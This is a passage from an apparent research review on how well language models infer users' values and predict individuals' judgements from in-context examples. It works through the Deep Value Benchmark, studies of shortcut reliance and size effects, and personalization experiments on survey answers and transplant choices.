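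All five differences were statistically significant, as was the pooled difference between larger and smaller models. But with about 12,000 answers per model, even a difference of 0.01 can be significant. The tests show that these particular models differ on these questions. Whether larger models in general score lower depends on how consistent the difference is across families, and there are only four. From the smallest to the largest model in each family, the rate changed by +0.06, −0.02, −0.11 and −0.13. The average change was −0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.19 to about +0.09.

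The evidence for a decline with size is therefore weak. According to the paper's abstract, larger models have a slightly lower rate, but the introduction's claim that size does not reliably improve the rate fits the figures better. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, so a smaller model's higher score does not necessarily mean that it inferred the user's values better.

Ashkinaze and colleagues do not propose a mechanism for the difference. They conclude that making models larger is unlikely to improve the rate on its own, and they cite earlier findings that larger models can be less truthful and more sycophantic (more likely to tell users what they want to hear).

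### Whether following the surface feature is a mistake

A lawyer who has chosen frequent updates forty times out of forty may simply want frequent updates. If an assistant decides that the lawyer really cares about avoiding harm and picks an agent that rarely reports back, the lawyer has good reason to be annoyed. The user is invented, so there is no fact about what the user wanted beyond the choices themselves. The benchmark scores the prediction based on values as better because values are assumed to matter more than surface features. That assumption is a claim about what assistants should do, not about what the choices show.

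Ashkinaze and colleagues accept much of this. They write that it is not always reasonable to predict the option with the value, because values are harder to see than surface features and do not guide every choice. They describe the perfect overlap between value and feature as a worst case that may not reflect how the two occur together in real life. They think differences between models or over time may be more useful than the rates themselves.

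If the surface feature is a reasonable explanation of the person's choices, though, a lower rate in larger models would mean only that they interpret ambiguous choices differently, not that they are less capable.

Their stronger reply is that the rates stayed below 0.5 even when the prompt told the models to follow values, which removes the doubt about whether that was the aim. This makes the low rates harder to excuse, but the models still had to decide which of the user's apparent reasons counted as a value, and they could have taken a wish for regular updates as a wish for openness. The instruction also narrowed the difference between sizes. The average fall in the rate from the smallest to the largest model in each family shrank from 0.05 to about 0.03.

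An assistant can also ask users about their values. *From Weights to Words* (2026) studies written summaries of the preferences a model has inferred from people's choices about moral dilemmas and films. People judge these summaries, and in some versions they can confirm or remove inferred preferences. These corrections supply the information that the benchmark's demonstrations leave out.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) avoids the objection by using opinions, where one answer is clearly right. It tests embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. Each item has an opening statement, a second statement that uses the same vocabulary to take the opposite side, and a third that expresses the same opinion as the first in different words. A model that captures opinions should rate the first statement as more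 similar to the third than to the second.

None of the families of embedding models reliably matched statements by opinion rather than vocabulary with the standard similarity measure. Sentence-T5-XL matched them by opinion 48.3% of the time, close to chance, and three other models matched them by vocabulary in 70 to 95% of cases. Accuracy was up to about 50 points lower than on ordinary data, where wording and opinion tend to go together. These models compare single statements and do not infer a person's values from a series of choices, so the test does not replicate the Deep Value Benchmark. The results do show that surface wording can dominate even when following it is plainly a mistake.

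### The age of the models

Meta, Google and OpenAI released the nine models between April 2024 and April 2025. Ashkinaze and colleagues posted their paper in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They published the dataset so that others could track newer models, but nobody appears to have published results for models released in 2026.

The average of 0.30 may therefore be out of date, just as older models' trouble with redefinitions no longer applies to GPT-6 Astra. Many current models also reason at length before they answer, which is different from writing a 50-word rationale, so the drop to 0.25 does not reliably predict how they would score.

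## Does closer following of examples explain the result?

Ashkinaze and colleagues found lower scores in some larger models but proposed no mechanism. The flipped-label experiments suggest an obvious one:

1. Larger models give more weight to the demonstrations in the prompt.
2. On the Deep Value Benchmark, the demonstrations fit a surface rule, such as "this user picks formal agents".
3. Larger models therefore follow the surface rule more often and score lower.

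The first premise holds fairly well for base models of the same family, and the second is true by design. But the conclusion does not follow, because the demonstrations fit the value rule as well as they fit the surface rule. Replacing "surface rule" with "value rule" gives an equally good argument that larger models should score higher.

### Why more weight on the evidence is not enough

As with the family doctors, every recorded choice fits both rules equally well, so its log likelihood ratio is 0 at any value of b. If a user has always picked formal agents that avoid harm, a model that starts with odds of 4:1 in favour of formality still has those odds after forty demonstrations.

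The calculation assumes that the model can identify both properties equally well. If it is instead 99% sure which option is formal but only 90% sure which one avoids harm, each choice by a perfectly consistent user is 1.1 times as likely under the formality rule as under the harm-avoidance rule (0.99 ÷ 0.90). Starting from even odds, four demonstrations give 1.5:1 for formality and forty give 45:1. If the model gives the examples half as much weight (b = 0.5), forty give about 7:1. In this case, a model that weighs its examples more heavily would lean further towards the surface feature.

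But the same calculation predicts that scores fall as the prompt gets longer, and they stayed almost flat. Differences in how closely models follow the examples can therefore explain little of the result, unless models stop accumulating this kind of evidence after the first few examples. That is conceivable, because Kossen and colleagues found a plateau with flipped labels, but their plateau came much later than the fourth example.

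### A version that works

The argument also needs a premise about which rule a language model follows when the demonstrations fit more than one. The simple model below, which is original to this report, supplies that premise.

Let f be the share of test answers that the demonstrations govern, and let q be the share of those answers that follow the value. The remaining answers ignore the user's record. They may be guesses, or they may reflect the model's own opinion of the two options. Since the benchmark uses each value as the preferred one in some trials and the rejected one in others, these answers should match the user's value about half the time. This gives:

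rate = 0.5 × (1 − f) + f × q

| Share of governed answers that follow the value (q) | Rate at f = 0.5 | Rate at f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

With q at 0.2, raising f from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the rate from 0.35 to 0.26, which is close to the difference between GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1. The larger model in this example has a lower rate only because it ignores the record less often. Its prior favours surface features no more than the smaller model's does. With q at 0.7, the same change raises the rate, because closer following lowers it only if the prior over rules already favours surface features.

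The value of f plausibly rises with size, because the part of the answer that follows the demonstrations grew steadily across Gao and Gao's four Qwen3 models. All nine models scored below 0.5, so q must be below 0.5 for each. Because q cannot be negative, f must be at least 0.52 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and at least 0.26 for the 8-billion one. Within those limits, a single score cannot determine both f and q. The drop in Llama 3's score from 0.37 for the smaller model to 0.24 for the larger could mean that f doubled while q stayed the same. It could also mean that both models always followed the record and q fell from 0.37 to 0.24, which would be a real shift towards surface features.

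The differences between values hint that the smaller model's answers contain more guesswork. If only f changes, the smaller model's rates for individual values should be closer to 0.5 by the same factor as its average, and the spread between them should shrink by that factor too. Llama's average is 0.13 below 0.5 in the smaller model and 0.26 below in the larger one, a factor of one half. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated intervals that allow for differences between values. These run from 0.34 to 0.40 for the smaller model and from 0.18 to 0.30 for the larger, so the smaller model's interval is also half as wide. GPT-4.1 nano's interval is about a third as wide as GPT-4.1's, while the averages predict a little over half. The intervals are a crude measure of spread, and rounding matters with differences this small.

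So does the effect of asking for a short rationale. This lowered GPT-4.1 nano's score from 0.35 to 0.21, but GPT-4.1's only from 0.24 to 0.19. Averaged over the four families, the largest model scored about 0.05 below the smallest without a rationale, but only about 0.01 below it with one. Perhaps writing a rationale makes a small model use the record more often, which raises f. It could also lower q, by drawing attention to the surface features that often appear in the rationales.

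A researcher could easily measure f directly by adding test questions that keep value and style together, as in the demonstrations. On these questions, an answer based on the record picks the user's usual combination under either rule, so accuracy equals 0.5 + 0.5f. If accuracy were 90%, f would be 0.8, and a benchmark score of 0.26 would then mean that q is 0.2. The dataset has 40 demonstrations for every combination of values and features, enough to show a model 20 and test it on the other 20.

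### Which rule models prefer

If q is below 0.5 on this benchmark, language models may show the same tendency on other tasks. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied this with ordinary text classification in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one of their prompts, every text labelled "1" was a favourable film review and every text labelled "0" was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on texts where the two rules give different labels, such as favourable restaurant reviews. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and each test had 1,200 items.

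In a comparison of davinci, a GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which also had instruction tuning and different training data, both models generally relied on sentiment rather than topic, length, final punctuation or capital letters. So models do not always rely on the shallower feature. They may rely on the deeper one when it is easy to see. Sentiment is usually plain in a review, whereas the Deep Value Benchmark's options never name the value.

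The two models' results differed on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the share of answers that followed a competing feature. For the last column, Si and colleagues changed half of the demonstrations so that only the competing feature fitted them all.

| Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002, half the demonstrations changed |
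|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% | 66.0% |
| Shared words | 69.5% | 39.2% | 51.9% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% | 40.1% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% | 35.4% |

The base model mostly followed genre and shared words, while text-davinci-002 preferred the task the dataset was made for. Even eight demonstrations that ruled out that task hardly changed how often text-davinci-002 relied on negation instead. The experiment didn't test the effect of size, because Si and colleagues left out smaller models, which often do no better than chance on such tasks.

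A preference for simple rules may be part of the explanation. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained small networks on two kinds of symbol sequence. In the simple kind, the next symbol depends on the last one. In the complex kind, it depends on the last three, and this family of rules can reproduce any simple sequence perfectly. The networks nevertheless used the simple rule whenever it was sufficient. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since the support for a family of rules is approximately:

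log support = log of the best fit − ½ × number of free parameters × log of the sequence length

With three possible symbols, the simple family has 6 free parameters and the complex one has 54. After 200 symbols that both fit equally well, the penalties are about 16 and 143 nats. The simple family scores much higher because the complex one spread its probability over many patterns that never appeared.

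Examples that are equally likely under two fixed rules favour neither, but they can favour a narrow family of rules over a flexible one that also fits. If a model took "formal" to cover only one pattern of choice and "avoids harm" to cover many, it would lean further towards formality with every example. The benchmark's flat scores are evidence against this too.

Deora and colleagues found the same preference in GPT-4. They gave it strings of five to seven binary digits with labels that matched both the first digit and the majority of three digits. On new strings where these differed, GPT-4 went with the first digit. When only the majority rule fitted the examples, it agreed with that rule more often. But the preference depends on training, since networks trained only on complex sequences did not switch to the simple rule when given simple ones.

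Grammar offers a case where the deeper rule is clearly correct. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) asked models to turn statements into questions. In the demonstrations, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving whichever auxiliary came first. The two rules give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the correct question starts with "Haven't". Even very large models sometimes moved the wrong verb. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations tended to improve accuracy on sentences where the rules agree, but not on sentences where they differ. Rationales similarly failed to help on the Deep Value Benchmark.

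### Whether the preference changes with size

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim that model size has an effect. They added a trigger, either a single word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to every demonstration with one of the two labels, so the trigger predicted that label as well as the meaning of the text did. They then put the trigger in test texts whose correct label was the other one. Accuracy dropped further in larger models, and they concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts.

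The averages below cover their three review datasets and one of offensive language, for the four OPT models.

| Parameters | Accuracy without a misleading trigger | With a misleading word | With a misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 71.1% | 57.1% |

The largest model lost the most accuracy partly because it started with the highest accuracy. With the misleading sentence, it still ended up slightly above the two smallest models. With the misleading word, it ended up lowest, but accuracy did not decline with size among the other three models, so the trend depends on one model. In the older GPT-2 family, the smaller model was already near chance on ordinary reviews, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

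Tang and colleagues also used Shakespearean and biblical style as triggers, and both lowered accuracy noticeably. These results are the closest to the benchmark's pairing of values with writing styles.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, paired one label with long texts and the other with short ones. Models from several families picked up the pattern, but in OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the effect did not consistently grow or shrink with size. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the effect generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and strengthened with more. This strengthening differs from the flat scores on the Deep Value Benchmark. The difference may arise because Schoch and Ji's paraphrase and inference tasks are hard, so the model identifies the intended property less reliably than length, and length then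 seems to fit the examples better.

Hindsight Neglect, the task about sensible and foolish bets, has the same structure, and McKenzie and colleagues classified it as a case of misleading examples. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on it falls below chance when training computation reaches around 10²² operations. A low q with a rising f would produce this decline, as models go from guessing to consistently following the wrong rule. But Wei, Kim and colleagues caution that accuracy on such tasks need not keep falling in larger models.

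"Following the examples" can also mean either copying the most similar one or applying the rules they illustrate. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts about made-up words. A prompt might define the endings "-or" as "big", "-um" as "one" and "-nak" as "many", show three of the four combinations of size and number, and ask for the fourth. For "big many wug", applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending from the most similar example, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um". Six models clearly favored the copied answer, eight favored the correct one, and three were in between.

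Size did not explain the grouping. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied from the examples, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters applied the definitions. The preference also changed within a single model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, during training. The most similar example had more influence at first, but the word in the question overtook it somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training text. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens.

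In one intervention, Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty that almost stopped the heads favouring the copied answer from attending to the copied ending, but the model still never produced the right word. By analogy, learning to ignore style would not by itself teach a model to recognise values, and its benchmark score might rise only to 0.5.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) reports a trend with model size that concerns f more than q. When larger language models learn from the prompt, they rely more on simple rules, as opposed to comparing a new case with earlier examples as a whole. On the Deep Value Benchmark, each test option shares either its value or its style with the user's earlier picks. The options could therefore tie on overall similarity, giving a rate near 0.5. A model that uses a single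 rule has to choose between value and style, which moves its rate above or below 0.5 depending on which rule its prior favours.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

Larger models may notice more surface features, post-training may have affected large and small models differently, or there may be no general effect to explain. The table shows the predictions of each of these possibilities and of the f and q version of closer following.

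| Experiment | Closer following, with a constant q below 0.5 | Larger models notice more surface features | Post-training differs between sizes | No general effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary value and style separately | Larger models learn both preferences better | Larger models improve mainly on style | Differences depend on the training | No consistent difference |
| Make the correlation imperfect, with some choices that favour the value over the style | Larger models switch to the value sooner, so the gap can reverse | Larger models keep to the style, or to another surface feature that still fits | Either size may switch sooner | Both sizes change about equally |
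| Add demonstrations with a perfect correlation | Rates fall until f stops rising, and smaller models may catch up | Smaller models' rates fall as they notice the style | The gap between sizes stays about the same | No consistent gap appears |
| Compare base and post-trained models of one family | The base models already show the gap | The base models already show the gap | The gap appears, or changes direction, after post-training | The direction varies between families at both stages |

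The test with an imperfect correlation is the most useful for separating the first two explanations. Suppose two models start with odds of 20:1 for the style rule, and the user sometimes gives up the preferred style to keep the value. Each such choice has a probability of 90% under the value rule and 10% under the style rule. The larger model, with b = 1, multiplies its odds for the value by nine after each choice, so it favours the value after two. The smaller model, with b = 0.5, needs three. The larger model's extra weight on the examples helps it here, but could not help when value and style always went together.

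Gema and colleagues found that examples with real outcomes can correct a reliance on the wrong features. They asked Claude Opus 4 to predict students' grades from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Without examples, longer reasoning made the model rely less on study hours, the most useful feature, and more on the others. When the prompt included 16 students and their real grades, the predictions stayed closely tied to study hours. Unlike real grades, the benchmark's demonstrations cannot show which features matter. However, the comparison did not include a smaller version of the model.

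Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) compared models of different sizes in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Each test sentence had two properties, such as whether the subject is human and whether the location is indoors, and only one of them determined the label. The properties varied at random across up to twenty examples, so the intended rule gradually became clear. Among OpenAI's base models, the smaller curie reliably did better than the larger davinci. If larger models followed examples more closely, davinci should have done better once the examples showed which property mattered.

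Training on human feedback reversed the order. It made the curie-sized model worse and the davinci-sized model much better, and the best davinci-sized version outperformed the human participants. The same kind of post-training can therefore help one size and harm another, which directly supports the third explanation. Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary language models on a small set of ambiguous examples. The fine-tuned models did better on unseen tasks than the models trained on human feedback, so training again made more difference than the number of parameters.

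Other comparisons also suggest that training has a large effect. Mueller and colleagues found that CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and more computer code in its training text, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions. Within GPT-3.5, the version trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback followed the deeper rule less often than the version fine-tuned on human demonstrations, although outsiders estimate that the two are the same size. Sorensen and colleagues also found that instruction tuning often weakens adaptation to individual people. All nine models tested on the Deep Value Benchmark had been through post-training, so its scores cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

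The idea that larger models detect more surface features has less support. It fits Shi and colleagues' theory that larger networks pick up more minor features and more noise, but the benchmark's surface features are prominent. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to miss the frequent updates in the legal example, so greater size should help more with the value, which is harder to detect.

There may also be no general effect of size to explain. The largest models in the four families have rates from 0.24 to 0.40, a much wider spread than the average difference of 0.05 between sizes. Gemini's rate rises with model size while the others fall. Closer following alone cannot explain the rise, because with q below 0.5, the larger Gemini model can score higher only if it follows the record less or has a higher q. The differences within Llama 3 and GPT-4.1 are too large to be sampling error, but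 their causes may differ between families.

Llama 3 is best suited to this comparison because Meta released base versions at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, so researchers could put the existing questions to the base and post-trained models at both sizes. If the base models score about the same, post-training probably created the gap. If the larger base model also scores lower, test questions that keep value and style together would show whether it follows the record more often or has a stronger preference for surface features.

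## Predicting a person's judgements from earlier answers

With real people, unlike the invented users of the Deep Value Benchmark, researchers can show a model some of a person's answers and check its predictions against the rest. But people agree about a great deal, so a model that knows the common view will often be right about someone without using that person's answers.

### Accuracy and gain from examples

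Suppose 70% of people agree with some statement. Model A predicts that everyone agrees, so its accuracy is 70%. Model B uses each person's earlier answers, and is right about 80% of the people who agree and 45% of those who don't. Its accuracy is 69.5% (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 45). Model A is slightly more accurate overall, even though it ignores the earlier answers and is wrong about everyone who disagrees.

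In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) studied algorithms that predict how individual people will rate a text. They found that the algorithms generally do better on people who tend to agree with others.

The gain from examples is more informative than raw accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the person's examples − accuracy without them

A larger model could predict a person's judgements more accurately even if it ignored their earlier answers, because it may know the common view better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, with average human preferences in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between the models' preferences and the human average was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10,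 so a tenfold increase in size typically reduced it by about 21%.

Larger models are not always better at predicting what people like. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on votes from a question-and-answer forum. The larger models were better at spotting flawed answers but no better at predicting subjective preferences.

A positive gain can also mislead, because a model may learn from one person's answers what people in general tend to say. To address this, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Across four public datasets, models' predictions explained only 1.8 to 10.8% of the variation in these deviations. Predicting the other participants' average answer scored 1.1 to 2.9 points higher than the language model on all four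 datasets.

Inconsistency in people's answers does not fully explain why the models predicted so little. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. The little that the models predicted was specific to the person. When Ahn and colleagues compared predictions with a different participant's answers, the share of variation explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.04%.

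### Answers to the World Values Survey

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the questions of the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They gave a model up to 200 statements that a respondent had chosen, then had it pick the statement the respondent was most likely to have chosen for each of 39 other questions. They tested 800 respondents and repeated the test with three different sets of 39 questions. Random guessing scored 45.4%.

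GPT-4o scored 54.8% without demonstrations, 60.6% with 50 and 63.5% with 200. The first 50 therefore accounted for two thirds of the 8.7-point gain. With a description of the person's demographics and no demonstrations, GPT-4o scored 60.3%, almost as high as with 50 demonstrations.

The gain depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | GPT-4o without demonstrations | GPT-4o with 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2% | 72.8% |
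| Migration | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| Social capital and trust | 53.9% | 71.8% |
| Economic values | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7% | 78.6% |

The 200 demonstrations covered nearly all of the remaining questions, so when GPT-4o predicted an answer about religion, they usually included several of the person's other answers on the subject. GPT-4o already predicted most people's answers about happiness correctly without demonstrations, so there was less room for improvement.

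The larger model was more accurate in each of the three families that allow a comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 63.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 55.9% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | not published | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 63.5% |
| Qwen2 | 72 billion | 63.6% |
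| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not published | 64.7% |

GPT-4o was the only model that Jiang and colleagues tested without demonstrations, so these figures cannot show whether the gain grows with size. The larger Llama led the smaller one by 15 points both on religion, where demonstrations helped GPT-4o most, and on science and technology, where they made almost no difference to GPT-4o. The lead on religion suggests that the larger Llama used demonstrations better, but the equal lead on science and technology weakens that inference. The paper is also inconsistent about the smaller Llama, which scores 54.3% with 200 demonstrations in a later comparison.

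Choosing the most popular answer among other respondents scored 65.0%, higher than every model in the table. This method has the advantage of using thousands of other people's answers to the same question. Still, a model given 200 facts about a person did no better than this method, which uses no facts about that person. On a version of the test with more finely graded statements, the demonstrations raised GPT-4o's score only from 33.1% to 35.6%, while the most popular answer scored 48.7%.

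Training made a much larger difference than size. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama to predict other respondents' answers from their records, and the best version reached 74.7% on the main test and 60.6% on the finer one. Some of that improvement must come from learning the common view, but the model also scored about 10 points higher than always choosing the most popular answer, so it had learned to use the individual's record too. A simpler method, a majority vote among the respondents whose records most resembled the person's, scored nearly as well, at 73.7% with the full pool of about 92,000 people.

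On the same survey in Spectrum Suite, instruction tuning made two of three models far too confident in their answers, a problem that accuracy does not measure.

### Examples, written profiles and demographics

Developers could give a model a written description of a person's values instead of the person's raw answers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests how much information such a description keeps. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short text about the values that seem to explain them. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and predicts the person's other ratings.

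To measure usable information, they fine-tuned a separate decoder for each kind of input, including one that received nothing about the rater, and tested them all on people who were not in the training data:

usable information = test loss with no information about the rater − test loss with it

The decoder without information has learned from its training how people usually answer, so the subtraction removes the effect of knowing the common view, which a comparison of raw accuracy would leave in. If that decoder typically gives a person's actual rating a probability of 50%, and the decoder with examples gives it 60%, the examples contain ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) = 0.18 nats of usable information. A profile that kept 70% of this would raise the probability from 50% to about 57%.

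The study used six datasets, but the two smallest gave noisy results. The four large ones covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. Raw examples were the most informative on these, followed by profiles and then demographics, except on political opinions, where demographics were more informative than profiles because they included party affiliation. Profiles from Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in the examples on all four.

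The encoder's size mattered somewhat. Profiles from Gemini 1.5 Pro significantly improved predictions on all four large datasets, while profiles from the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 did so on all but the toxicity dataset. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that profiles improve with scale. But the larger Gemma model improved predictions on the same three datasets as the smaller one, despite being three times its size. Gemini was also trained differently, and Google has not published its size. The decoder always had 9 billion parameters, so the study does not test whether a larger model gains more from the raw examples.

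Profiles can also show how specific judgements are to each person. Sorensen and colleagues replaced each person's own profile with the best match from a shared set. On political opinions and toxicity, a set of only eight profiles worked about as well as individual profiles. The eight profiles kept much less of the information on hate speech and moral judgements. For some questions, then, an assistant may only need to work out which of a few common types a user belongs to.

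The details a summary leaves out also seem to affect how well a model predicts a person's answers. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) compared two kinds of 100-word memory that a model wrote from a person's interview. One kept concrete facts, and the other described traits without mentioning any particular object, place or event. The concrete memory scored slightly higher, 0.264 against 0.248. Giving the models the interview history and the person's screening answers raised their scores by 0.062 to 0.087 compared with giving them only the question.

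### Who should get the kidney

The clearest failure to use a person's examples comes from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on moral choices. It used the decisions of 132 people who each considered 40 pairs of patients in need of a transplant. The patients differed in age, alcohol use and number of dependents. The models received 20 of a person's decisions and predicted the other 20, answering as that person. They also made the same predictions without any examples.

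| Model | Without examples | With 20 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.47% | 64.24% | +5.77 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 56.20% | 57.95% | +1.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.29% | 57.47% | +1.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.93% | 60.98% | +1.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.23% | 64.10% | −0.13 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 53.51% | 51.01% | −2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 60.51% | 57.19% | −3.32 |
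| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.94% | 54.36% | −5.58 |

The average barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.4%. With 2,640 predictions per model, chance could account for changes of up to about 2.5 points, so only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly improved.

Dickerson and colleagues also fitted two small conventional models to 20 of each person's decisions. A decision tree predicted the other 20 with 76.56% accuracy, and a neural network with 82.44%. Neither model had prior knowledge of patients or people, so the examples contained plenty of information about how each person would choose, but the language models did not extract it when prompted. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the neural network scored 76.1%, while the language models averaged 47.8% with examples and 46.5% without.

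The network's job was easier in one respect, because it received the patients' attributes as numbers and could only relate them to a choice. But the prompts also stated every attribute plainly, which makes the failure more surprising than the low scores on the Deep Value Benchmark. The pairs of patients also varied at random, so the examples could show whether someone puts age or drinking first.

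Much of what the models missed was how people choose in general. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the first 30 decisions pooled from all 132 people, then tested them on each person's last 10. The prompts described the patients but not the person deciding, so the models could not learn individual preferences. Accuracy still rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. A small network trained on the same pooled decisions scored 76.6%, about 6 points below the networks fitted to individuals, although the two tests used different numbers of decisions.

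So the examples in the prompt could have helped by correcting a model's mistaken idea of what most people prefer and by showing how this person differed from them, but they did neither reliably. One possible reason is that the models started with rigid priorities of their own. In a related test, both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. If a model has a strong preference like this and gives the examples little weight, 20 decisions may not be enough to change its predictions.

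Size does not explain which models improved. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, but V3 lost 5.6 points and R1 gained 1.1. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason at length before they answer, so reasoning may help a model use the examples. Among the fine-tuned models, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters reached 76.7%, while Gemma 3 with 27 billion reached 72.1%.

Training also worked better than prompting in *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,079 people rated how strongly social media posts expressed each of 19 values. The study used a fine-tuned language model and adjusted its predictions to each user with a few of that user's own ratings. This predicted individuals' ratings more accurately than a language model with examples in its prompt did. The study concerns how people perceive values more than what they would choose, since a person can see humility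 in somebody else's post without valuing it.

### Newer evidence on gain and size

Of the 2026 studies, *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how the gain from examples varies with model size. Its 169 participants said whether they were comfortable with someone sharing a piece of sensitive information, such as a friend's or colleague's private news. Each scenario had nine versions, which differed in detail and in how easily a reader could identify the person concerned. Twelve models then predicted a person's nine decisions in a new scenario, with either no history or that person's decisions from up to six earlier scenarios (at most 54 decisions).

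Six scenarios raised accuracy by as much as 11.4 points. Guo and colleagues presented the history in three ways: with the full text, with only labels for detail and identifiability, or as bare decisions. The differences between models were revealing:

- With bare decisions, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, failed to beat their own predictions without any history.
- With the full text of six scenarios, GPT-5.4 reached 72.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.0%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama never exceeded 59.7% in any format.
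- Replacing the labels with the full text raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.8 points. It helped several of the smaller models little or made them worse.
- Going from one scenario to six added 7.1 points for GPT-5.4. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters lost 1.0 point between four and six.

Guo and colleagues conclude that more capable models make better use of what the scenarios mean, while smaller ones tend to rely on how detailed and identifiable the information is. This is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models generally relied more on the easy features of a person's choices. But those features are good evidence here, since people accepted 74% of the vaguest anonymous versions and only 29% of the most detailed ones that identified somebody. Any person's history would show some of that pattern, so part of the gain may come from learning what people in general accept.

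It is also unclear how much size contributed, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts and GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering. Within the Llama 4 and Qwen3 families, whose sizes are public, the larger models generally did better, but Guo and colleagues caution that size alone does not determine performance.

Ahn and colleagues found less improvement in newer models. GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of personal variation when it was given an empty description of the person, 2.19% when given demographics, and 4.44% when given a full record of earlier survey answers and test results. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other models they compared explained between 2.19% and 3.44%. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, explained 9.00% from the same records, though it also learned from other participants' answers to each question.

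Fine-tuning made one model's answers vary almost as widely as real people's, but in both pairs that Ahn and colleagues compared, the fine-tuned model was worse at predicting how a person would differ from the average on particular questions. Jiang and colleagues had trained their Llama on other people's answers to the same questions it would later face. One of the fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues compared was instead trained on a different survey and had to apply what it learned to new studies, which is closer to an assistant's situation.

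Model size has a clearer effect on predictions about groups. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model eight of a respondent's earlier answers, with or without the respondent's demographics. In all five model families tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences between demographic groups in a US survey.

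However, these differences came mostly from the demographic label. When a prompt paired one person's answers with another person's demographics, the predictions largely followed the demographics. In seven of the models, demographics alone reproduced 40.4% of the group differences, and adding the eight answers raised this only to 41.8%. The larger models may therefore contain more information about groups without making better use of an individual's answers. Larger models also do not reliably do better on broader tests of personalization. In *LUNAR* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored below the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

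## What this means for personalization

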